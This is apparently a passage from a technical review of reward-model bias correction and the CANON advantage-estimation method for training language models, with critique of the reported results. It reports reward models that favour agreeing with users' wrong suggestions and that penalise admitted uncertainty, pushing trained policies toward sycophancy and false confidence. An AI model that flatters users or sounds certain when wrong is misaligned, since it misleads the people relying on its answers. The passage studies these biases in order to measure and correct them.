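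None of the five models passed. The DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers. It could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones of ordinary length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when the correct one was long. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A developer who assumed that reward models favour length and added a length penalty, as others have done on problems with checkable answers, would worsen the bias in these newer models.

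### Removing a direction from the reward model

The correction uses a difference of means, like the detector that failed in training. Fein and colleagues chose the method because it had performed best at detecting concepts in an earlier benchmark. They collect the reward model's last-layer activations for many wordy answers and for concise answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. For a new response with activations $h$, they subtract the part that lies along this direction:

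$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the component, $\alpha=0.5$ halves it, and $\alpha=1.5$ reverses its direction and leaves it half as large.

A reward model typically turns its last-layer activations into a score with a weighted sum, $w\cdot h$. In that case the correction changes the score by

$$-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p).$$

The factor $w\cdot p$ is positive if the reward model favours length and negative if it penalises length. Suppose $p\cdot h$ is 2 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Full correction then lowers the long answer's score by 1 if $w\cdot p$ is 0.5, and raises it by 1 if $w\cdot p$ is −0.5. The designer must decide that length should not affect the score, but need not know which way the reward model is biased. A length penalty lowers the scores of long answers even when the reward model already penalises length.

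On RewardBench2, which tests reward models on varied requests, the correction reduced the rank correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and response length from 0.61 to 0.07. But for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. This rise need not mean a stronger bias, because longer answers to varied requests may contain more of what people asked for. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference when correctness is the same, and do not aim for a correlation of zero.

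All five reward models were also biased against admitted uncertainty. They preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer included this phrase. Training on such rewards would encourage a policy to sound certain even when it was wrong.

The correction reduced the models' general penalty on uncertain wording but kept some useful information about when hedging was appropriate. Each model still scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and uncertain answers higher on questions where it had ranked a wrong one first.

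The best correction strength differed between models. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which statement each reward model scored highest. They then measured the rank correlation between that choice and whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. The table shows these correlations, where higher is better.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
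|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full correction doubled the correlation for the two Skywork-Qwen models but removed most of it for the two Llama models, which had started with the highest values. The Llama models' preference for confident statements apparently carried information about correctness. At $\alpha=1.5$ the correlation was close to zero for every model. The designer no longer has to choose a direction, but too strong a correction still lowers the correlation.

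A reward model can also favour an answer because of its position in a list of options. Fein and colleagues found differences of 2 to 28 percent between positions, with DeBERTa strongly favouring the last option. The correction significantly reduced this variation in three of the five models.

The corrections only slightly reduced the models' general ability. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 percent to 69.3 percent when the corrections for length, position and uncertainty were combined. This was far less than the 5-point loss Fein and colleagues had set as acceptable, a loose standard about equal to the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

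They also tested the length correction on best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes many answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers to each GSM8K question, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. On open-ended requests, it improved the length-adjusted quality of the chosen answers for four of the five reward models.

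Selection is a milder test than reinforcement learning, because the model writing the answers does not adapt to the reward. Fein and colleagues did not study what policies learn from their corrected reward models. The collapse in the detector experiments is a reason for caution about difference of means, although a false alarm there could remove a response's whole reward, whereas an inaccurate direction here shifts the score by an amount that depends on the response.

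### Biases that resisted the correction

Fein and colleagues class two biases as too complex for this method, one of which is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. They computed how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models, and compared each model's figure with the median of the other nine. A response with an unusually high figure for one model is typical of that model's style. This measure of style correlated with the reward in all five reward models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in size, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, accounting for 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how the rewards ranked responses. Training on such a reward could favour familiar phrasing over better answers. The bias is hard to remove because style is mixed up with content and may affect the reward differently from prompt to prompt.

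The other bias is agreement with the user, which is also the one most relevant to GPT-4o. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly when no user had suggested an answer. They then added a user's suggestion, either right or wrong, to each question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model favored the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
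|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

Even the best model agreed with the user's mistake on nearly a quarter of the questions it could otherwise answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so on more than half. It was almost perfect when the user was right, so it would have ranked first on a test that included only correct suggestions.

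The linear correction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. An answer that agrees with the user matches the suggestion whether the user is right or wrong. The reward models appear to represent this match along much the same direction as evidence that an answer is good, so subtracting that direction removes both. To distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, a reward model would have to use its ability to identify the correct answer, which all five had shown on the same questions before the user made a suggestion.

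## CANON: letting correctness decide which direction is better

Fein and colleagues removed a property's influence on the reward, so they did not have to choose which direction was better. When a checker can verify answers, a developer can instead keep that influence and use correctness to set its direction. Conditional Advantage Estimation (CANON), which Chen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, does this by splitting the responses to a problem into two halves by a metric such as length and comparing their accuracy. Training can then favour longer or shorter responses on that problem, depending on which half is right more often.

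### From one group to two halves

CANON changes only how training computes advantages. For each prompt, it takes these steps:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, 16 in the experiments, and a checker gives each a reward $R$ of 1 or 0.
2. The algorithm sorts the responses by the metric, for example their length or their average token entropy.
3. It cuts the sorted list in the middle, which gives one half with higher values and one with lower values.
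4. It computes the mean reward of each half.
5. It gives every response two advantages, one measured against the other half and one against its own:

$$A^{\text{inter}}=R-\bar R_{\text{other}},\qquad A^{\text{intra}}=R-\bar R_{\text{own}}.$$

6. It mixes the two with a weight $\mu$ between 0 and 1:

$$A^{\text{CANON}}=\mu A^{\text{inter}}+(1-\mu)A^{\text{intra}}.$$

In a group of eight responses sorted by length, the long half might have rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and the short half 1, 1, 1, 0, giving means of 0.25 and 0.75.

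| Response | Inter-group | Intra-group | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Short, wrong | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| Long, correct | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Long, wrong | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The inter-group advantage reinforces correct short responses three times as strongly as correct long ones and penalises wrong long responses three times as strongly as wrong short ones. The intra-group advantage does the reverse, and Dr. GRPO treats both lengths alike.

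If the two halves swap rewards, so that the long half has 1, 1, 1, 0 and the short half has 1, 0, 0, 0, a correct long response gets an inter-group advantage of 0.75 and a correct short one gets 0.25. The preferred direction changes from short to long without any change in settings. A length penalty would have favoured the short responses in both cases.

### CANON as an added advantage term

Because the halves are equal in size, the mean of the whole group is the average of the two half means. Rearranging the formula for CANON around that mean gives

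$$A^{\text{CANON}}=R-\mu\bar R_{\text{other}}-(1-\mu)\bar R_{\text{own}}=\underbrace{R-\tfrac12\big(\bar R_{\text{own}}+\bar R_{\text{other}}\big)}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}+\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)\big(\bar R_{\text{own}}-\bar R_{\text{other}}\big).$$

CANON is therefore a form of advantage shaping. It adds a term to the Dr. GRPO advantage, as a length bonus does, but the data determine the term's sign. In the example with $\mu=1$, the term is +0.25 for every short response and −0.25 for every long one. At $\mu=\frac12$ the term is zero, so Dr. GRPO is a special case of CANON, as Chen and colleagues point out.

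CANON's added term avoids two of the faults that made length penalties dangerous. It is zero whenever all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because the two halves then have the same mean reward. In such groups under GRPO, a length term alone determines the advantages, however small its coefficient. CANON's term also cannot make a correct answer's advantage negative or a wrong answer's positive, because CANON subtracts a weighted average of two accuracies from the reward, and that average always lies between 0 and 1.

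### What the weight μ controls

A policy can become more accurate on a problem in two ways. It can write more responses of the kind that succeeds more often, or it can succeed more often within each kind. Let $q$ be the probability that a response has a metric value above the current median, and let $\rho_H$ and $\rho_L$ be the accuracies above and below it. Overall accuracy is $\rho=q\rho_H+(1-q)\rho_L$. At the median $q=\frac12$, and holding the median fixed, the gradient is

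$$\nabla\rho=(\rho_H-\rho_L)\nabla q+\tfrac12\big(\nabla\rho_H+\nabla\rho_L\big).$$

Dr. GRPO follows this gradient on average, apart from a constant factor. In a large group, CANON's extra term contributes $(2\mu-1)(\rho_H-\rho_L)\nabla q$, so the total becomes

$$2\mu(\rho_H-\rho_L)\nabla q+\tfrac12\big(\nabla\rho_H+\nabla\rho_L\big).$$

The weight $\mu$ thus scales the pressure to move from one half to the other without changing the pressure to improve within each half. Compared with Dr. GRPO, CANON doubles the pressure to move at $\mu=1$ and removes it at $\mu=0$. In the example, the average advantage of the short half is 0.50 with $\mu=1$, 0.25 with Dr. GRPO and 0 with $\mu=0$.

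CANON therefore removes the choice between "longer is better" and "shorter is better", but designers still choose whether to follow the trend in the data or go against it. A value of $\mu$ above ½ strengthens the trend, while a value below ½ works against it, because a correct answer from the less accurate half then gets a larger advantage than one from the more accurate half. Even $\mu=0$ only cancels the trend on average, without reversing it. With this setting, if all the short responses are right and all the long ones wrong, every intra-group advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from those responses.

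When the metric is entropy, Chen and colleagues see a use for both high and low $\mu$. If confident responses succeed more often, a high $\mu$ makes the model exploit what it already does well, while a low $\mu$ gives more credit to uncertain responses that succeed. They also vary $\mu$ during training. One schedule sets it to 1 minus the batch's average accuracy, so training strengthens the trend while the model fails most problems and opposes it once the model solves more than half. After a short warm-up, another schedule lowers $\mu$ from 1 to 0.4 along a cosine curve, three times over 150 steps.

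The tradeoff for this control is that CANON follows the gradient of accuracy only at $\mu=\frac12$. Its baseline depends on which half the response falls in, and a baseline that depends on the response can change the average update, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains.

In *Stratified GRPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived a similar decomposition but reached the opposite conclusion to inter-group CANON. They trained models that can query a search engine while answering, and sorted responses into categories by number of searches. The ordinary advantage equals the advantage within a response's own category plus the difference between that category's mean and the overall mean. They call this difference "cross-stratum bias" and remove it, as CANON does at $\mu=0$. They also divide by the standard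 deviation within each category. They argue that a shared baseline discourages responses from low-scoring categories even when those categories contain good strategies the model hasn't yet explored.

Their results support the argument for search. Trained with GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B settled at about one search per question and averaged 33.3 percent on seven question-answering benchmarks. Trained with their full method, which mixes in some of the ordinary GRPO advantage, it made about 2.5 searches per question and averaged 41.6 percent. But "bias" is a misleading name for the difference they remove, which is the part of the accuracy gradient that rewards choosing a better category. By their own analysis, the remaining update follows only the gradients within categories.

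Whether to follow a trend therefore depends on why one half scores higher. A kind of response may score badly because it suits the problem poorly or because the model has not yet learned to use it well. The correctness scores look the same in both cases, so correctness alone cannot determine which $\mu$ to choose.

### A weight on long responses

Some developers want shorter responses even when length makes no difference to accuracy. For them, Chen and colleagues add a weight $\alpha$ that multiplies the rewards of long responses in the inter-group comparison:

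$$A^{\text{inter}}_\alpha=\begin{cases}R-\alpha\,\bar R_{\text{long}} & \text{for a short response,}\\ \alpha R-\bar R_{\text{short}} & \text{for a long response.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$ and every answer correct, short responses get an inter-group advantage of +0.1 and long ones get −0.1. When every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero. The weight restores a preference for one direction, but only in groups that contain correct answers.

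The experiments with $\alpha$ use $\mu=\frac12$, which halves these values to ±0.05. At that setting, the weight lowers the Dr. GRPO advantage of each correct long response by $(1-\alpha)/2$, leaves that of each wrong long response unchanged, and raises that of every short response by $(1-\alpha)/2$ times the accuracy of the long half. In the original example with $\alpha=0.9$, the advantage of a correct long response drops from 0.50 to 0.45, that of a correct short one rises from 0.50 to 0.5125, and that of a wrong short one rises from −0.50 to −0.4875.

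A short wrong response thus gets a slightly higher advantage, but never a positive one, so training cannot reinforce a wrong answer for being short.

The weight also sets how much accuracy is traded for brevity. Averaged over the long half, the inter-group advantage is $\alpha\bar R_{\text{long}}-\bar R_{\text{short}}$, which is positive only if the long half is more than $1/\alpha$ times as accurate as the short one. With $\alpha=0.9$ the threshold is about 1.11, so a long half with eight correct answers is still favored over a short half with seven, because 8/7 is about 1.14. With $\alpha=0.8$ the threshold is 1.25, and the short half is favored.

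Correct long answers can now have negative advantages, a problem that also concerned the developers of Metis. At $\alpha=0.9$ and $\mu=\frac12$, this happens only when all sixteen answers are correct. At $\alpha=0.5$, the lowest value that Chen and colleagues tried, it happens when at least thirteen are correct.

In a group of correct answers, the longer half gets −0.05 whether its responses are longer by a few tokens or by thousands. As with DDCA, the pressure towards brevity therefore has no natural stopping point. But CANON does not divide by the standard deviation, so the pressure stays as weak as the designer made it.

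### Why the halves are equal, and what they amplify

Chen and colleagues justify the equal split with a theorem about a condition such as "longer than 2,000 tokens". A response meets the condition with some probability $p$ that the designer does not know, and responses that meet it differ in accuracy from those that don't. The algorithm sorts responses by length and puts a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of them in the longer group. Theorem 1 states that the inter-group advantage is larger in magnitude than Dr. GRPO's for every $p$ only if $\lambda=\frac12$.

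The proof compares averages. Under Dr. GRPO, the average advantage is $(1-p)d$ for responses that meet the condition and $-pd$ for the rest.

Suppose $\lambda\ge p$. All the responses that meet the condition are then in the upper part, and the lower part has accuracy $a_-$. Their average inter-group advantage is $a_+-a_-=d$, which is always larger than $(1-p)d$ in size. Among the remaining responses, a share $(1-\lambda)/(1-p)$ lies in the lower part and has an average advantage of $-(p/\lambda)d$ against the upper part. Those in the upper part average zero against the lower part. Together they average

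$$-\frac{p(1-\lambda)}{\lambda(1-p)}\,d,$$

which exceeds $pd$ in size only if $\lambda<1/(2-p)$. If $\lambda<p$ instead, the same argument with the two parts exchanged requires $\lambda>p/(1+p)$.

Only the equal split, $\lambda = ½$, works for all values of $p$, because the upper bound $1/(2-p)$ falls to ½ as $p$ approaches 0 and the lower bound $p/(1+p)$ rises to ½ as $p$ approaches 1. A designer who knew that $p=0.3$ could choose any $\lambda$ between about 0.23 and 0.59. With the equal split, the average advantage grows by a factor between 1 and 2, and it doubles when exactly half the responses meet the condition.

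The theorem uses the symbol for a single response's advantage, but it does not hold for single responses. In the worked example, the correct long response has an inter-group advantage of 0.25, half its advantage under Dr. GRPO. Only the averages grow in magnitude, from 0.25 to 0.50 for the short half and from −0.25 to −0.50 for the long half. The proof also treats sampled shares as equal to the underlying probabilities, which is accurate only for large groups.

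By Theorem 2, splitting by one condition does not amplify the influence of another, independent one. The published proof relies on the fact that the growth factors above depend only on $p$ and $\lambda$ for the condition used in the split, so the other condition's frequency and effect on accuracy cannot change them. The identity for CANON gives a more direct argument. If a property is independent of length, responses with that property fall equally often in both halves. The added term is positive in one half and equally negative in the other, so it averages to zero over those responses and leaves their average advantage the same as under Dr. GRPO.

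Few properties of a response are independent of its length. Suppose 70 percent of the responses that check their own work fall in the long half. With $\mu=1$ and the accuracies of the original example, the added term averages $0.7\times(-0.25)+0.3\times0.25=-0.10$ over these responses. Training then somewhat discourages checking because responses that check their work tend to be long, even if checking caused none of the errors.

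### When length is only a symptom

Hard problems create a misleading correlation between length and error. Comparing responses within a group removes it, because they all answer the same problem and its difficulty cannot explain why one half of the group does better.

An early mistake can also make a response both long and wrong. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from two small models and found that longer responses to the same problem were less often right. In the cases they read, the extra length usually followed an early mistake, such as a wrong approach. To test this explanation, they cut wrong responses short and let the model continue from the cut. For most of these responses, the chance of success had already dropped markedly after the first 20 percent of the text. Cutting the later text of such a response would not have made it correct. *Re²*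 instead rewards the model for abandoning a poor start and solving the problem afresh, with no length term in the reward.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ten reasoning models. They collected 16 responses per question in mathematics and science and compared each response with the average for its question. For most models, shorter responses were more often correct, especially on harder mathematics problems, though longer responses sometimes did better on easier ones. The share of reasoning steps that belonged to abandoned attempts predicted correctness more consistently, and was a significant predictor for all ten models in both subjects.

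To find out whether abandoned attempts cause errors, Feng and colleagues deleted them from wrong responses and let the models continue from the shortened text. When they removed the last failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent when the attempt stayed in. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 27.3 and 16.5 percent. This is better causal evidence than their other test, in which they chose the response with the fewest abandoned steps from 64 responses. That test shows that the measure predicts correctness, but it does not change how the model reasons.

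If length mostly reflects failed attempts, splitting responses by length penalises the wrong thing. A response that corrects an early mistake is long and correct, but its inter-group advantage is only 0.25 in the example. CANON accepts any metric that can rank responses, so a developer could split by the share of abandoned steps instead. Measuring that share takes a lot of compute, however. Feng and colleagues used another language model to turn each response into a graph of its steps.

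CANON has one protection against misleading correlations that a fixed penalty lacks, because it remeasures the gap between the halves at every update. If training shortens responses so much that accuracy suffers, the longer half of each group should start to do better, and the added term then favours length. This works only while the policy still produces responses that differ enough in length for the difference to matter. A weight $\alpha$ below 1 also delays the reversal, since the longer half has to be ahead by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$.

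Comparing two halves also assumes that accuracy only rises or only falls as the metric increases. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured accuracy at different response lengths, relative to the average length of correct responses to the same question. On questions that a model solved some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that average and fell on both sides. On very easy and very hard questions, length made little difference. Suppose the shortest quarter of the responses is right 25 percent of the time, the two middle quarters 75 percent and the longest quarter 25 percent. Both halves then have an accuracy of 50 percent, so CANON adds nothing, even though accuracy depends strongly on length. If the shortest quarter were right 50 percent of the time, the short half would have an accuracy of 62.5 percent and the long half 50 percent. With $\mu$ above ½, CANON would then favour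 the very short responses as much as the moderately short ones, which are right more often.

The pattern also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten classes by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3 percent in the third and fourth classes and was 44.4 percent in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in the longest class was 84.4 percent, a few points below its peak. These classes mix easy and hard problems, so difficulty may explain much of DeepSeek-R1's decline. Still, the contrast suggests that a length penalty tuned on one model could be wrong for another, which is a reason to measure during training which direction is better.

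### Halves of eight responses

With only eight responses in each half, one half often leads by luck. If a model solves a problem half the time and length has no effect, the two halves will still differ in accuracy in 80 percent of groups, and by at least two correct answers in 45 percent. If short responses succeed 60 percent of the time and long ones 40 percent, the short half leads in 72 percent of groups, the halves tie in 14 percent, and the long half leads in the other 14 percent. In those last groups, CANON with a high $\mu$ favors long responses even though short ones are more likely to be correct.

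On hard problems, a single response often determines which direction CANON favours. If a model succeeds 5 percent of the time, two thirds of the groups of sixteen that contain both right and wrong answers have exactly one right answer. When the group is split by length, the half with that answer has a mean reward of 0.125 and the other half has a mean of 0. The inter-group advantage is 1 for the correct response, 0 for the seven wrong ones in the same half and −0.125 for the eight in the other half, so only the wrong responses in the other length half are penalised. The effect on any one group is small because the added term is proportional to the gap between the halves, and its size here is only 0.0625.

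Yang, Chen and colleagues found that correct answers to hard problems get too small an advantage in small groups. This finding does not apply directly to CANON's halves, because one half can contain only wrong answers while the other includes a correct one. In the example with one correct answer in sixteen, that answer should have an advantage of 0.95. The inter-group comparison gives it 1, which is too high, and the intra-group comparison gives it 0.875, which is too low.

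These errors are equally likely to favour either half, so most of them average out over many groups. If the metric is unrelated to correctness, the inter-group advantage equals the true advantage on average, the intra-group advantage is 7/8 of it, and Dr. GRPO's is 15/16 of it. An irrelevant metric therefore changes only the scale of the average update, making it about 7 percent larger or smaller than Dr. GRPO's. In a control run, Chen and colleagues split the groups at random and measured the same average accuracy in mathematics as with Dr. GRPO.

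Individual updates become noisier. For a problem the model solves half the time, the mean of eight rewards typically misses the true success rate by 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the mean of fifteen that RLOO would use. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, consider even sixteen responses too few for an accurate baseline. They mix each problem's mean with the mean over the other problems in the batch, and give the batch mean more weight when the individual means are unreliable. With four responses per problem, this baseline led to less noisy updates and higher accuracy than RLOO's. Like RLOO's, it leaves the average update unchanged. The same mixing could make the means of CANON's halves less noisy, but the baseline would still depend on the half, so it could still change the average update.

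Zhu and colleagues had the same difficulty with categories with only a few responses. They added back part of the ordinary GRPO advantage, which raised the average score of the Qwen2.5-3B base model from 36.7 to 41.6 percent. The instruction-tuned version gained only 0.6 points. Moving $\mu$ towards ½ in CANON has a comparable effect, because it shrinks the added term, including both its noise and any real trend.

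## What the experiments with CANON show

Chen and colleagues tested CANON on three open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama3.1-8B. They trained the Qwen models on 45,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Llama's average reward on these problems stayed below 0.2, so they trained it on 35,000 easier ones that Llama models could solve at least once in eight attempts.

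Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench, MATH-500 and GSM8K. The average gives each benchmark equal weight. Scores on AIME and AMC are averages over ten attempts per problem, and the others come from a single attempt. They also tested the models on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out which person lives in which house, owns which pet and so on. The puzzles came in three sizes, with more than a thousand, a million and a billion possible arrangements. The training data were all mathematics, so the logic scores measure how well the training carries over to a different task.

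### Splitting responses by entropy

The table gives accuracy in percent and average tokens per response for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The CANON runs split each group of responses into two halves by entropy. With $\mu=1$, CANON compares each response only with the other half of its group, and with $\mu=0$, only with its own half. Clip-Cov is an earlier method that slows the fall in entropy by leaving certain tokens out of the update.

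| Training | Mathematics | Tokens | Logic | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 2,046 | 0.2 | 3,303 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 3,730 | 17.2 | 9,406 |
| RLOO | 55.7 | 2,537 | 18.0 | 10,610 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.7 | 1,522 | 26.2 | 4,896 |
| Entropy bonus | 56.3 | 2,389 | 18.5 | 8,207 |
| Clip-Cov | 56.1 | 1,344 | 26.5 | 4,045 |
| CANON, μ = 1 | 57.6 | 1,466 | 25.7 | 4,415 |
| CANON, μ = 0 | 54.7 | 2,959 | 29.1 | 3,101 |

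With $\mu=1$, CANON scored 1.9 points higher than Dr. GRPO in mathematics but half a point lower in logic. With $\mu=0$, it scored a point lower in mathematics but 2.9 points higher in logic. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they split responses by how often the model reflected on its own work, relative to response length. In that experiment, CANON scored 56.6 percent in mathematics and 21.0 percent in logic with $\mu=1$, compared with 55.1 and 27.3 percent with $\mu=0$.

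The gain in mathematics came mainly from three benchmarks. Scores rose from 27.7 to 32.7 percent on AIME 2024, from 83.2 to 87.0 on MATH-500 and from 48.4 to 51.7 on OlympiadBench. The AMC score rose slightly, GSM8K did not change, and AIME 2025 fell from 20.3 to 18.7. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but accounts for 44 percent of the average gain.

The entropy bonus of Cheng and colleagues scored 18.5 percent on logic, but Chen and colleagues do not say which algorithm they added it to. If it was GRPO, as in the original experiments, the bonus helped on both tasks, since GRPO alone scored 17.2 percent on logic and 53.8 percent on the other task. If it was Dr. GRPO, which scored 26.2 percent on logic, the bonus lowered that score by nearly eight points.

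Chen and colleagues also report that the lead of $\mu=0$ over Dr. GRPO grows with puzzle size. On the 7B model, the differences were −0.1, 3.4 and 5.2 points from the smallest puzzles to the largest. On the other two models the differences shrank, from 4.0 to 1.8 to −0.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 3.2 to 2.9 to 0.6 on Llama.

The logic scores may depend heavily on whether a model finishes its answer. In the 7B table, every trained model that averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens on the puzzles scored above 25 percent, and every one that averaged more than 8,000 scored below 19. RLOO averaged 10,610 tokens, more than the model could write in any response during training, so many of its answers were probably rambling or unfinished. Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gain at $\mu=0$, based on reflection. They counted phrases associated with checking, setting sub-goals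 and backtracking. Late in training under $\mu=0$, responses with more of these phrases began to earn higher rewards than those with fewer, and the logic score rose quickly at the same time. Under Dr. GRPO and $\mu=1$, responses with more of them kept earning lower rewards. Both explanations rest on correlations, and both could be true.

### How much the scores vary by chance

Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. However, some of their runs should have produced nearly the same model, and the differences between these runs give a rough idea of the noise.

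The first version of the CANON paper, from September 2025, describes a control in its main text that split each group into random halves and trained with $\mu=1$. The model scored 55.7 percent in mathematics with 1,557 tokens per response, almost exactly like Dr. GRPO, so the gain from splitting by entropy doesn't come from splitting alone. Another control doubled every Dr. GRPO advantage, and the model scored 56.1 percent in mathematics and 25.1 percent in logic. RLOO, which differs from Dr. GRPO only by a constant factor, also scored 55.7 percent in mathematics.

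These four runs lie within 0.4 points of one another, so a gain of 1.9 points looks larger than chance would produce. Dr. GRPO's score moved more when the settings changed. It was 56.6 percent with a shorter context window and also with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response.

On logic, however, RLOO scored 18.0 percent and Dr. GRPO 26.2, a difference nearly three times the gain that CANON achieved with $\mu=0$. Doubling the advantages changed the logic score by only 1.1 points. Either the implementations of RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ in some way that the paper does not describe, or chance can move the score by several points.

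The choice of test problems also adds uncertainty. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the problems used to compare two trained versions of a newer model. On AIME 2024, the 3.4-point gap between the two versions had a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 9.1, even with 32 attempts at each problem. CANON's 5-point gain on the same benchmark could therefore be much smaller on another set of competition problems.

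Randomness in the model's answers matters less. When *CARE-RL* (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B four times each, scores had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.7 points on MATH and 1.7 to 3.2 on AIME. Averaging ten attempts, as Chen and colleagues did, would reduce the AIME figures to between 0.5 and 1. Their gain of 19 problems out of 500 on MATH-500 is also larger than resampling the answers would usually produce.

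### What changing μ does

The strongest evidence that CANON's weight, $\mu$, has a real effect comes from seven further runs on the 7B model. Chen and colleagues used a shorter context window of about 4,000 tokens, again split responses by entropy, and varied only $\mu$ between runs. Setting $\mu=0.5$ gives Dr. GRPO.

| μ | Mathematics | Logic | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2 | 27.1 | 2.40 |
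| 0.2 | 54.9 | 25.1 | 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 56.0 | 24.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 23.8 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 56.7 | 25.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 56.4 | 22.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 22.5 | 0.15 |

Entropy falls with each increase in $\mu$. This suggests that the more confident half of a group was usually the more accurate one, because a high $\mu$ strengthens whichever trend is present in the correctness scores. Performance mostly improves with $\mu$ in mathematics and mostly gets worse in logic. In 19 of the 21 possible pairs of settings, the one with the higher $\mu$ did better in mathematics, and in 18 it did worse in logic. If $\mu$ had no effect, an ordering at least this regular in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 190 attempts for mathematics and once in 66 for logic.

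Most of the improvement in mathematics occurs below $\mu=0.5$. The score barely changes from 0.5 to 0.8, and the gain over Dr. GRPO depends on the single run at $\mu=1$, which was 1.3 points better. This result and the 1.9-point gain in the main experiment together make a small gain on the 7B model fairly credible.

A very low $\mu$ is also risky. If Chen and colleagues used natural logarithms, an average entropy of 2.40 means that the model was as uncertain at a typical token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. They also report that the training reward declined markedly with $\mu=0$. Llama trained this way averaged 23,961 tokens per answer on mathematics problems, compared with 9,476 under Dr. GRPO. Both averages exceed the training limit of 8,192 tokens, so Llama seems to have often failed to stop, and $\mu=0$ made this worse.

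### Choosing a schedule for μ

Because $\mu=1$ was better in mathematics and $\mu=0$ in logic, Chen and colleagues tried starting with a high $\mu$ and lowering it during training. The accuracy schedule sets $\mu$ according to the batch's share of wrong answers, and the cosine schedule repeatedly lowers it from 1 to 0.4. The table gives accuracy in mathematics, then in logic.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama3.1-8B |
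|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 55.7 / 26.2 | 46.4 / 12.8 | 22.0 / 14.9 |
| μ = 1 | 57.6 / 25.7 | 46.1 / 12.8 | 22.1 / 13.7 |
| μ = 0 | 54.7 / 29.1 | 45.1 / 14.7 | 20.8 / 17.1 |
| Cosine schedule | 56.7 / 29.2 | 46.9 / 10.8 | 22.6 / 18.9 |
| Accuracy schedule | 57.0 / 28.3 | 46.8 / 17.0 | 22.1 / 17.7 |

The improvement in mathematics at $\mu=1$ did not carry over to the other two models, whose scores changed by −0.3 and 0.1 points. At $\mu=0$, however, all three models lost 1.0 to 1.3 points in mathematics and gained 1.9 to 2.9 in logic.

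Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that CANON based on entropy "consistently outperforms prior methods across three LLMs" in mathematics and logic. For that comparison, they chose the cosine schedule for the 7B model and Llama, and the accuracy schedule for the 1.5B model. The choice matters because the cosine schedule lowered the 1.5B model's logic score from 12.8 to 10.8 percent. The first version of the paper reported only the chosen schedule for each model, so readers could not see this drop.

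The two versions are also unclear about how the schedule was chosen. An appendix says that the choice was "based on training performance", but the main text says that the results come from a schedule that did well in both scenarios. Training performance could not have revealed the fall in logic scores, because the training data contained no logic puzzles. For all three models, the chosen schedule has the higher sum of test scores, as one would expect if the test results guided the choice, though this could be a coincidence.

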